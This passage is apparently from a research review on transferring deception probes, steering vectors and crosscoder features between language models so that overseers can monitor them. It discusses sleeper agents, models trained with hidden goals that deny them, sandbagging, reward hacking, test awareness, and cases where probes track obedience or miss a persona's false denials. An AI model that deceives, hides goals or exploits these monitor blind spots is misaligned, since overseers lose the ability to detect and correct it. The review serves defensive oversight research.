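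Reserved features can end up encoding whatever the shared ones fail to capture. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tests for this by placing an extra penalty on reserved features, which pushes the crosscoder to encode a signal in the shared features when it can. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) penalizes a group of explicitly shared features less than the rest, so that they capture the common variation.

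Jiralerspong and Bricken applied their design to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching text. Among the features reserved for Qwen was one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful answer instead of its usual refusal. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Comparing two other models, they unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls copyright refusals.

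To check these features without relying on the crosscoder, they fitted an ordinary linear map between the two models on paired activations, used it to transfer each feature's direction to the other model, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. All the features named here received the highest score for exclusivity, but most features the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the random seed. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but the American exceptionalism feature did not.

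When a feature is exclusive to Qwen, its direction has "no direct linear analogue" in Llama, as Jiralerspong and Bricken put it. Llama may still have the concept but represent it nonlinearly or over several layers.

Ognev and colleagues provide some evidence on how common model-specific features are. Their shared dictionary has 32,768 features for the four models. All four models used 10,776 of these on at least 0.1% of tokens, two or three used 1,650, and only one used 1,144. Almost all the rest were too rare in every model to classify.

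Even 1,144 may be too high. When Ognev and colleagues increased their sample from 20,000 tokens to 100,000, only 22% of the features that had seemed specific to one model remained so. Another 36% turned out to be shared, and 42% fell below the threshold for use, but 92% of the features common to all four models kept that status. The strengths of the supposedly specific features also had a median correlation of 0.84 between models, close to the 0.91 for the common ones.

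The training method favours shared features because it rewards reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' feature strengths. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing this reward lowered the typical correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70, so the reward produces some of the agreement, but much of it remains without it. The single dictionary shared by all the models explained 80% of the variance in their activations on average, compared with 83% for separate autoencoders.

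Two models can share a feature but use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well a description of each feature matched the text that activated it. These scores correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for the features' effects on the models' output correlated at only 0.48. A monitor that only reads a shared feature may therefore transfer more reliably than an intervention that depends on what the model does with it.

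## Do probes and steering directions still work when moved between models?

Probes and steering directions often keep working when moved between related language models, but some concepts transfer almost fully and others hardly at all. Nearly all the evidence comes from paired alignment, and most of the rest comes from models that share a base model, so they need no map between them. None of these studies tests class-based alignment, but their results set the standard it would have to meet.

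### Two maps between a small and a large model

Chen and colleagues, whose study appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, worked with a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. For each pair they trained two affine maps (a matrix plus a constant offset) between the residual streams. T↑ takes the small model's activations to the large model, and T↓ takes the large model's activations to the small one. If x and y are the two models' activations for the same token, training minimises

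‖T↑(x) − y‖² + ‖T↓(y) − x‖² + ‖T↓(T↑(x)) − x‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(y)) − y‖²

with each term averaged over the entries of the activation. The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activation, and the last two make the maps undo each other. The training data were 180,000 web texts, cut to 512 tokens each (128 for Gemma), with no labels.

Training two maps avoids having to invert one, which is impossible when the widths differ. To use the small model's probe on the large model, the researcher applies it to T↓(y). Since T↓ is affine, the score w·T↓(y) + b is an ordinary linear probe on y. To use the small model's steering vector on the large model, the researcher multiplies it by the matrix of T↑ and omits the offset, because the vector is a change in activation rather than an activation.

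Chen and colleagues checked the maps by stitching one model's early layers to the other's later ones and measuring the loss on the next token. Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Stitching Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). But when they mapped the 2B model's activations up and back down again, the 2B model's loss was 2.53, almost unchanged. The mapped activations therefore kept nearly all of the small model's information, in a form that the large model's later layers couldn't fully use. (Training rewards an accurate round trip, so the figure of 2.53 is less impressive than it looks.)

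The opposite round trip matters more for monitoring, because an overseer who reads a large model through a smaller one can't see whatever is lost in the smaller model's space. Sending the 9B model's activations to the 2B model and back raised the loss from 2.36 to 2.66.

The probe tests covered eight yes-or-no classification datasets. In the Pythia pair, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter model and applied through T↓ was, on average, about as accurate as one trained directly on the 160-million-parameter model. Chen and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't list them. They also tested sparse probes, which use 1 to 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. Without retraining, the transferred sparse probes beat randomly chosen features on most datasets but did poorly on those about programming code and language. Retraining the classifier on the same transferred features restored the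 accuracy, so the features had kept the information and only the old weights and threshold no longer suited them. Retraining requires labelled examples from the new model, which the overseer hoped to do without.

### Steering in twenty languages

For steering, Chen and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 answer in another language when nothing in the prompt asked for it. They took the difference between the average activations on the target language and on English, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction v. They then changed each activation h to

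h + (z̄ − h·v)v

where z̄ is the average of h·v over text in the target language. This sets the activation's position along v to a typical value for that language. After moving v to the other model, they rescaled it to length 1 and calculated z̄ again there, so the new model still had to process some text in the target language.

The table gives the percentage of answers to 163 prompts that were in the target language, for eight of the 20 languages. "Native" means a direction computed in the model itself. Without steering, the percentage never exceeded 1%.

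| Language | 2B, native | 2B, moved from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, moved from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 20 languages, the average success rate fell from 54% with the native direction to 29% with the transferred one in the 2B model, and from 32% to 22% in the 9B model. The 9B gap understates the loss because native steering failed for several languages. In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the native direction worked less than 10% of the time and the transferred one 53% to 69% of the time. Chen and colleagues summarise transfer as the transferred success rate divided by the native rate, capped at 1, so these four languages count as perfect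 transfers even though native steering rarely worked.

Directions for languages that were more common in the web text transferred better. The maps were fitted on the same kind of text, which probably had too few Czech or Latvian examples for the maps to get those directions right. Deceptive chatbot answers are also rare on the web. An overseer could add some to the fitting text without labelling them, as long as both models process them.

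Steering was also weaker in the chat versions of the Gemma models, where the directions represented instructions about answer format. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they left the special tokens that mark conversation turns out of the training data, but computed the steering vectors at the end of prompts that contained them. Overseers mostly monitor chat models, so they would need to fit their maps on chat-formatted text.

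How well a feature transfers also depends on its type. Chen and colleagues had a language model change the content of sentences while keeping their structure. They classed a feature as structural if it was active on every version, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Deception is presumably semantic, so good average results are weak evidence of how well a deception direction would transfer.

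### A labelled reference model

Puri and colleagues moved concepts between model families as well as between model sizes. As their reference, they used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 labelled features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and mapped it to versions of GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama. Because the models split text into different tokens, the team kept only the highest value that each feature or unit reached in a sentence. They fitted the maps on 500,000 sentences and tested them on another 500,000.

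They compared five ways of fitting the map. The first uses the covariance between each reference feature and each unit of the new model, and the second uses the correlation. The third, Semantic Lens, describes a unit by the average reference activation over the sentences that activate it most. The other two are linear regression and a Procrustes rotation, with each sentence's activations scaled to length 1.

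| Method | Ranking sentences by concept | Finding the right feature | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.97 | 32.2 |
| Correlation | 0.23 | 0.25 | 11.5 |
| Covariance | 0.23 | 0.16 | 7.5 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.18 | 0.80 | 5.1 |
| Linear regression | 0.17 | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| Random baseline | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Native steering | – | – | 37.8 |

The first two columns are for layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The ranking score is average precision, which is 1 if every sentence that activates a reference feature ranks above every sentence that doesn't. The second score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct feature, so 0.97 means the correct feature nearly always came first.

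The steering column gives faithfulness, averaged over five layers of the same Llama model. Faithfulness is the share of texts that mention a concept with steering, among those that would not mention it otherwise. If 10% of texts mention gardening without steering and 40% do with it, the score is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 33 out of 100. Puri and colleagues tested ten everyday concepts, such as gardening and video games, using 136 to 171 synthetic sentences for each. They computed one steering vector from these sentences in Llama and another in the reference model, then mapped the second to Llama.

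Vectors mapped with Procrustes came within 5.6 faithfulness points of native ones on average, but the gap varied by layer. The mapped vectors scored 2.8 points higher in layer 3 and 14.4 points lower in layer 19, where native steering worked best. The scoring is also lenient for both, because it uses the best result over a range of steering strengths and counts only whether the concept appears, so a vector that made the text repetitive could still score well.

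The comparison doesn't settle which map an overseer should use. It included neither CCA nor ridge regression, and ordinary regression's score for finding the right feature strangely fell from 0.85 with 10,000 sentences to 0.03 with 500,000. Procrustes' score rose steadily from 0.36 with 1,000 sentences to 0.94 with 50,000. An overseer might therefore need tens of thousands of sentences, but none of them need labels.

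### Other ways to move a steering direction

A researcher can also fit a map without running any text through the models. A language model has an output vector for every token, so the vectors of two models with the same tokens can be paired by token. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the method, Emb2Emb, which samples 100,000 tokens and fits a linear map between their vectors by least squares. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used it to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions, and to move vectors between GPT-2 models. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the originals.

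This success is a little surprising. Suppose model B's last-layer activations are M times model A's, and the two models give the same outputs. B's output vectors must then be (M⁻¹)ᵀ times A's, because the product of activation and output vector has to stay the same. Multiplying by (M⁻¹)ᵀ is the right way to move a probe, but it generally gives the wrong direction for steering unless M is a rotation. So either the maps between these models are close to rotations, or steering works even with a fairly inaccurate direction.

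*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* tested two ways to steer a 9B Gemma model with a vector from a smaller one, and found that mapping the vector's sparse autoencoder coefficients worked better than mapping the hidden state itself. The autoencoder may have removed incidental variation from the hidden state, but the comparison is too small to show this.

Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, also used a linear transformation to move steering vectors between language models. According to Puri and colleagues, Huang's team learned the transformation from small contrastive datasets (texts with and without a concept). Of the studies here, this one has data requirements closest to those of class-based alignment.

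### Harmful requests, hidden triggers and deception

None of the steering tests described so far measured a safety-relevant concept across a new pair of model families. The best evidence on a safety probe comes from Tsatsos, who took probes that detect harmful requests in base models and reused them on those models' successors without any map. Each base model had two successors, a chat version and a reasoning version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 samples from its larger R1 model.

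The probes were trained on 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, where even safe requests can sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. On held-out types of prompt, the probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the reasoning models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On a second set of prompts, mainly from OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

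Geometry explains much of why the probes still worked after the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by up to 35°. If the two classes are round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes did better than this in the reasoning models, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation. Part of the turn may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

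However, a probe's AUC can stay stable even when its threshold no longer works. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Thresholds also failed to carry over between sets of prompts. One that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe requests caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. An overseer would therefore need some labelled examples to set the threshold again, even for a direction that transfers well.

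It is also unclear how much of the transferred signal was about harm. A classifier given only the text scored 0.64 on OR-Bench, and the base models' probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20. Some of the signal probably came from alarming vocabulary, which any model of the same language will represent.

Other work that Tsatsos reviews suggests that tools usually still work after a model is trained further, with exceptions. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. One trained on the first Gemma 2B reconstructed the activations of its chat version poorly. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that some training methods give a model a distinct mechanism for refusing requests. An overseer would most want to notice a change like that, and it could also stop the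 old monitor from working.

For hidden objectives, the closest evidence is a 2024 experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to do harm. A direction computed from a contrasting pair of prompts could detect the trigger. The directions worked across sleeper agents that had different hidden goals but the same base model, and failed across base models. An overseer can therefore reuse a direction without a map among models that share a base model, but needs some form of alignment to reuse it across base models.

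*Rift* (2026) tested deception directly and found that a linear probe transferred across model families, languages and ways of eliciting the lie. The average AUC was 0.873 between formats within one family and lower between families. But deceptive and honest prompts can differ in length, and transfer between families became more fragile once the test controlled for this. The result for one model, Phi-3, remained unresolved. Transfer between languages held even when prompt lengths were strictly matched. A deception direction may well be partly shared between families, but some of the apparent transfer could come from the structure of the prompts.

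### Which of the four tests do the studies pass?

The three most detailed studies differ in what they measured.

| Test | Chen and colleagues | Puri and colleagues | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates classes on new inputs | Mostly, but sparse probes failed on code and language | Fairly well (AUC 0.81–0.86) | Ranking yes, threshold no |
| Matches individual inputs within a class | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
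| Works for a concept that played no part in the fit | Yes, for most concepts | Yes, for everyday concepts | No map to test |
| Changes behaviour as expected | Only for common languages | Yes, for everyday concepts | Not tested |

Both Chen and colleagues and Puri and colleagues pass the third test almost by design, because they fitted their maps on general text without labels, and every probe or steering vector was new to the map. This test would be much harder for a class-based map to pass. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* passes the behavioural test in most of its cases, and *Rift* passes the first test, with the reservation about length.

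The obvious gap is in the second test, because Puri and colleagues could find individual features but didn't search for individual texts. Kim and colleagues ran that search on other models and found it much harder when all the texts came from one category. None of the studies in the table measured whether steering also changed unrelated behaviour, so the passes on steering are incomplete.

### Can two networks fit together and still use different information?

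Researchers have often taken successful stitching as a sign that two networks represent similar things. They join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, train only the linear layer between them, and count the networks as compatible if the combination performs as well as the network that supplied the later layers. *Model Stitching* (2023) found that late layers also fitted into much earlier ones, although each layer had been expected to match only its neighbours.

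Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can be compatible even when they have almost nothing in common. They trained one network to classify patches of plain colour and another to read grey handwritten digits. They then joined the two networks with a linear layer trained to match each colour to a digit. The digit network scored 99.0% on digits, and the stitched network scored 100% on the colour patches.

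Smith and colleagues found that even random numbers worked. They made ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to each to produce thousands of fake activations. When these were stitched into the digit network, it classified them with full accuracy. A version for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scored 97% to 100% in the later layers of a network that scored 76% on real photographs. They also stitched a network for ten kinds of photograph into a birdsong classifier. The pair scored 88% when joined just before the final layer, compared with the classifier's 78% on birdsong.

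Smith and colleagues attribute this to clustering, and accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters. The algebra also supports this explanation, because an affine map can send ten points to any ten targets if the points span nine dimensions after centring. When the training signal is a class label, the linear layer only has to move ten cluster centres, and it doesn't matter what put the inputs into those clusters. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked too, especially in later layers.

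The objection therefore applies fully to class-based alignment, which also moves one set of class means onto another. As a result, a probe that detects honesty in model A could detect topic instead when moved to model B.

The language-model studies are less vulnerable to this problem. Chen and colleagues trained their maps to reproduce the other model's activation for each token, a method called direct matching. Their map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium has about 0.8 million weights and had to fit up to 92 million tokens, so it couldn't succeed by moving a few clusters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends direct matching as a compromise between comparing the shape of two representations and comparing only their effect on the output.

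But direct matching can also be misleading. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one image classifier on ordinary pictures and another on pictures with a coloured pixel that indicated the class. Without the pixel, the second network did little better than chance. Yet when they fitted a map between the networks on pictures that contained both clues, the ordinary image content and the pixel, the networks seemed highly similar in the deep layers, whether the map had to reproduce labels, outputs or activations. The clues always appeared together, so either one predicted the other.

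They address this by changing the pictures used to fit the map. For each real picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activation almost matches its activation for the original. A network that relies on the pixel can treat the result as a picture of a cat even if everything else is noise. The second network, which relies on the rest of the picture, will respond quite differently. A map fitted on such pictures therefore works on ordinary ones only if both networks ignore the same things. With this method, the similarity between the pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their random starting weights remained more similar.

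Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they note that nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are. Still, an overseer could try a simpler version with text by taking a lie that A's probe detects and rewording it in several ways that leave A's score almost unchanged. If the transferred probe's score on B changes with the wording, B's side of the map depends on something that does not affect A's probe.

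## When would class-based alignment beat a probe trained afresh?

Class-based alignment could beat a fresh probe mainly when an overseer has labelled lies from model A but none from model B, has other labels for both models, and can't run the same prompts through both. Fitting the map between the models takes labelled examples from each, and an overseer who has labelled lies from B can train a probe on B directly. The labels also fix only the directions between class means, so the map carries over a new concept only as far as that concept falls within the span of those directions.

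### What model A contributes

With two classes, model A's data add almost nothing, because class-based CCA then amounts to training a separate linear classifier on each model. If the overseer has 100,000 labelled answers from A and 20 from B, the direction in B depends only on the 20 from B. A's data provide a scale and a threshold for the score, but the overseer can set those from B's labels too.

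So scarce labels in B are no argument for a two-class map. They are an argument for a paired map, which needs no labels. Take the earlier example in which whitened activations have 4,000 directions and the two classes lie 2 standard deviations apart. A probe estimated from n texts per class has a cosine with the true direction of about

2 / √(4 + 8,000/n)

If a paired map carried A's probe to B with an error of 30°, the probe's cosine with the correct direction would be 0.87. A fresh probe would need 6,000 labelled texts per class to do as well, or 150 if B's activations varied in only 100 directions.

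An overseer with 50 labelled lies from B could combine them with the probe transferred from A. The overseer would start from the transferred weights w₀ and choose new weights w that minimise the classification error on B's examples plus κ‖w − w₀‖². The larger κ is, the closer the result stays to the transferred probe, and setting κ near zero amounts to training a fresh one. However, w₀ also carries over any nuisance variable that A's probe was tracking.

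### Labels for something other than deception

The objection doesn't apply when the map is fitted on labels for something other than deception. For example, the overseer might have labels for topic, language and tone from both models, but labels for deception only from A. The shared labels can't be used to train a deception probe on B, but a map fitted on them might let the overseer use A's probe on B.

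How well this works depends on the span of the class means. In the same example, a probe that uses every direction has an AUC of 0.92. If deception pointed in a random direction relative to the other classes, a map fitted on 20 classes would give an AUC of about 0.54, one fitted on 200 about 0.62, and one fitted on 2,000 about 0.84. A random direction is a pessimistic assumption, because classes such as fiction, sarcasm and sales talk may share something with deception. Before using B, the overseer can check whether the classes are sufficient by retraining A's probe on only the directions they fix. If that probe fails in A, there is no reason to expect it to work in B.

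Hundreds of fine-grained classes therefore help with new concepts, but they require a lot of labelled data. With 100 answers per class, 200 classes take 20,000 labelled answers from each model. The classes must also exist in both models, and they may not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie detectors on three types of lie that the detectors were not trained on. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer when a user has stated a harmful intent. In the second, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. Llama has examples of all three types, Gemma only of the third, and Qwen only of the first two. Gemma and Qwen therefore share none of these classes, so a map from one to the other could not use them.

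With Supervised Hyperalignment, pooling many models into one template doesn't save labels in the newest one, because the template depends almost entirely on the number of classes, and 50 models would produce the same template as two. A template built with rotations would keep the distances between classes. If half-truths fell midway between honest answers and outright lies in 50 models, an overseer could guess where they fall in B without collecting examples there. But the guess would be wrong for a model whose half-truths fall among its honest answers, which is the kind of model an overseer most needs to catch. Pooling did help the speech decoders, but there each class came with a time course, and the new patient still had to supply labelled recordings.

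The remaining option is to combine labels with paired prompts, as multi-view linear discriminant analysis does. This helps when the overseer has to compress the activations, because the labels help preserve a direction that PCA might discard. But it requires running the same prompts through both models, and an overseer with that paired data can also fit a ridge regression, which discards no directions. The advantage of adding labels should shrink as the number of shared prompts grows.

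### When does the new model lack labels?

Whether labels from B are scarce depends on the kind of falsehood. *Telling FIBS* distinguishes contextual falsehoods from introspective ones. A contextual falsehood contradicts something established earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a tool the model just used. An introspective falsehood can be checked only against the model's own beliefs, as when the model falsely denies having a hidden goal.

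Labels for contextual falsehoods do not depend on the model, so one labelled set works for every model that reads it. The FIBS dataset has 163,016 such transcripts in 28 families and has been used to train probes on nine models. Getting labelled data for B therefore takes only the computing time to run the transcripts through it. Running the same transcripts through both A and B also produces paired data, which removes the need for a class-based map.

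An overseer would most like to use model A to help detect false statements that model B makes about itself. The same denial can be honest from one model and false from the other, so someone has to label each model's statements separately. Class-based alignment on deception needs those labels for B.

The FIBS results also weaken the best argument for class labels, that the deceptive state may arise only when a model writes its own answer. Other models or people wrote nearly all of the transcripts that each model read. Probes trained on them still detected misbehaviour by agents acting on their own in SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent pursues a hidden side task during ordinary work. Accuracy kept rising as training data was added, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. An overseer with thousands of labels would probably gain more by adding them to a direct probe's training data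 than by using them to fit a map.

### Instructed lies and unprompted ones

Every method that uses labelled lies depends on how those lies were obtained. The easiest way is to instruct a model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* counts a reply as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This rule works on any model, but an overseer wants to catch lies that a model tells without being asked to.

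Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt set out a scenario and a true fact, then asked about the fact. In one set, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive by fabrication or omission. In the other, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it had. The directions from honest to deceptive answers in the two sets had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. So the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception share a component, but a large part of each is not shared.

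Probes transferred better in one direction than the other. The table gives balanced accuracy, where 50% is guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 100% |
| Unprompted lies | Instructed lies | 98% |
| Unprompted lies | Unprompted lies | 93% |
| Instructed lies | Unprompted lies | 89% |

The last row matters most for oversight, and 89% is respectable, although it is the best result over several choices of token position. Results were much worse with finer labels. A probe trained on instructed lies to separate fabrication, omission and honesty correctly classified only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of unprompted omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for a probe trained on unprompted lies. This counts against splitting deception into many classes to determine more of the map, since the finer distinctions failed to generalise.

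Luikham also found that probes detected deception best on the tokens of the answer, while steering directions had the strongest effects when taken from the last token of the prompt. On that last token, a probe for unprompted deception was right 53% of the time. An overseer who wants to transfer both a monitor and an intervention may therefore need a separate map for each position.

A class-based map fitted on instructed lies would have the same gap. It would match the direction for instructed lies in A to the one in B, with a correlation of 1 and a high AUC on new instructed lies, but it would miss the part of unprompted deception represented along other directions. Fixing the map would require examples of unprompted lies from both models, while a direct probe would need them only from B.

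### Probes that track obedience

Some probes trained on instructed lies may not track lying at all. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as a helpful assistant. This definition is debatable because a model playing a flat-earther on request isn't clearly deceiving anyone, though the user still receives a false answer.

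Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested did well at first. But every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true one with the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In another test, they used questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one.

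| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
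| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first row describes essentially the method used to build the deception probe in the running example. An AUC of 0.17 means the probe usually scored the correct answer as the more deceptive one when that answer disobeyed an instruction. Only one of the eight earlier probes scored above 0.5 on this test, and it ranked answers the wrong way round on two of the other tests.

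The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the data for the last test, so the probe's perfect score there is unsurprising. Its result with a shared prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters like those in that test. Von Klinski and colleagues expect other confounders to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

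Any two chat models are likely to share an obedience feature, which a class-based map would easily match. A probe transferred from A to B would then make the same mistakes on both models, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Better training data fix this problem for both a direct probe and a map, but using a map adds no protection against it.

### How broadly can one probe generalise?

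Results from single models are mixed and depend heavily on how varied the training data are. Natarajan and colleagues found that one universal probe improved the average AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. They recommend that organisations identify the kinds of deception they are worried about and deploy a probe for each. A two-class map can carry only one direction, so it could not transfer such a set of probes.

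Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes as lie detectors during a model's training to decide which answers a costly reviewer should check. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception in the trained model fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. But false positives could rise to impractical levels if the detector's training data came from a different source than the answers it screened.

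*Telling FIBS* reports the most encouraging results. Its probes, trained mainly on contextual falsehoods, also detected introspective ones. It tested them on eight models with hidden goals, including seven from a study by Cooney and colleagues in which lie detectors had performed close to chance. On five of the eight, the probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997. The lowest AUC was 0.63, for a model trained to underperform in mathematics. *Telling FIBS* argues that this model may not have believed it had the goal. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the behaviour.

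Asking these models whether they had answered truthfully worked about as well as probing them. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUC was 0.91, the same as for one of the best probes, although the probes had a clearer lead in SHADE-Arena when the researchers allowed only 1% false positives. An overseer should try this question on B before building any map, because it needs labels only to set a threshold.

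The stronger probes also need more input than a class-based map provides. They use activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange. On Kimi K3, a large open model, they reached an AUC of 0.98 in SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.89 for an ensemble of linear probes. To transfer one of them, the overseer would need a map for each layer that worked on single tokens, and a map fitted on one averaged activation per answer would not be enough.

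### A high score says little about what else is in B

Even if a class-based map scores perfectly on every test of honesty, B's activations could still change in any direction that the labels don't fix without affecting the score. One of those directions might represent a hidden goal, or a suspicion that the current conversation is a test.

One of the models in *Telling FIBS* shows how a feature can escape even a good detector. The researchers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free tier. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those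 denials, but an overseer who tested only on the free tier would still have missed that the model steers business customers.

A paired map from A to B at least leaves a residual to investigate, although the overseer can't tell from the residual alone what the unexplained variation means. Even a small residual could contain a rare feature, because rare features contribute little variance.

### Reading activations as text

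Tools that translate activations into text can reveal features that nobody thought to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

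Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. An automated auditor with the tool identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, without access to the training data that instilled it. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, though it never said so.

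However, the descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes mention details not in the transcript. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript would take too much compute.

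Anthropic has nevertheless used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations has become more urgent. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their output may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

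### Choosing among the options

Direct probes can need little data. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The company found the direction for it by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples, and reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data. Anyone can run such examples through a new model to train a probe for it.

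Some detectors need no labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

| Method | What it needs from model B | What it can show | Main weakness |
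|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | Labelled examples | Whether B's activations predict the label | May track something that accompanies the label |
| Class-based map | Labelled examples, plus matching classes from A | Whether both models separate the same classes | Says nothing about differences within a class |
| Paired map | The same prompts as A | Which of A's features B's activations predict, and how much remains unexplained | Does not explain the remainder |
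| Individual neurons | Descriptions of what the neurons do | Whether a known neuron responds to the concept | Usually weaker than a trained classifier |
| Activation-to-text tool | Reinforcement learning on two copies of B | Themes that nobody labelled | Can invent details, and costs too much to run everywhere |

An overseer with full access to B would normally start with a direct probe and add a paired map where labels are scarce. The text tool is more useful for investigating cases the probe flags, or for sampling transcripts to look for problems that no probe covers.
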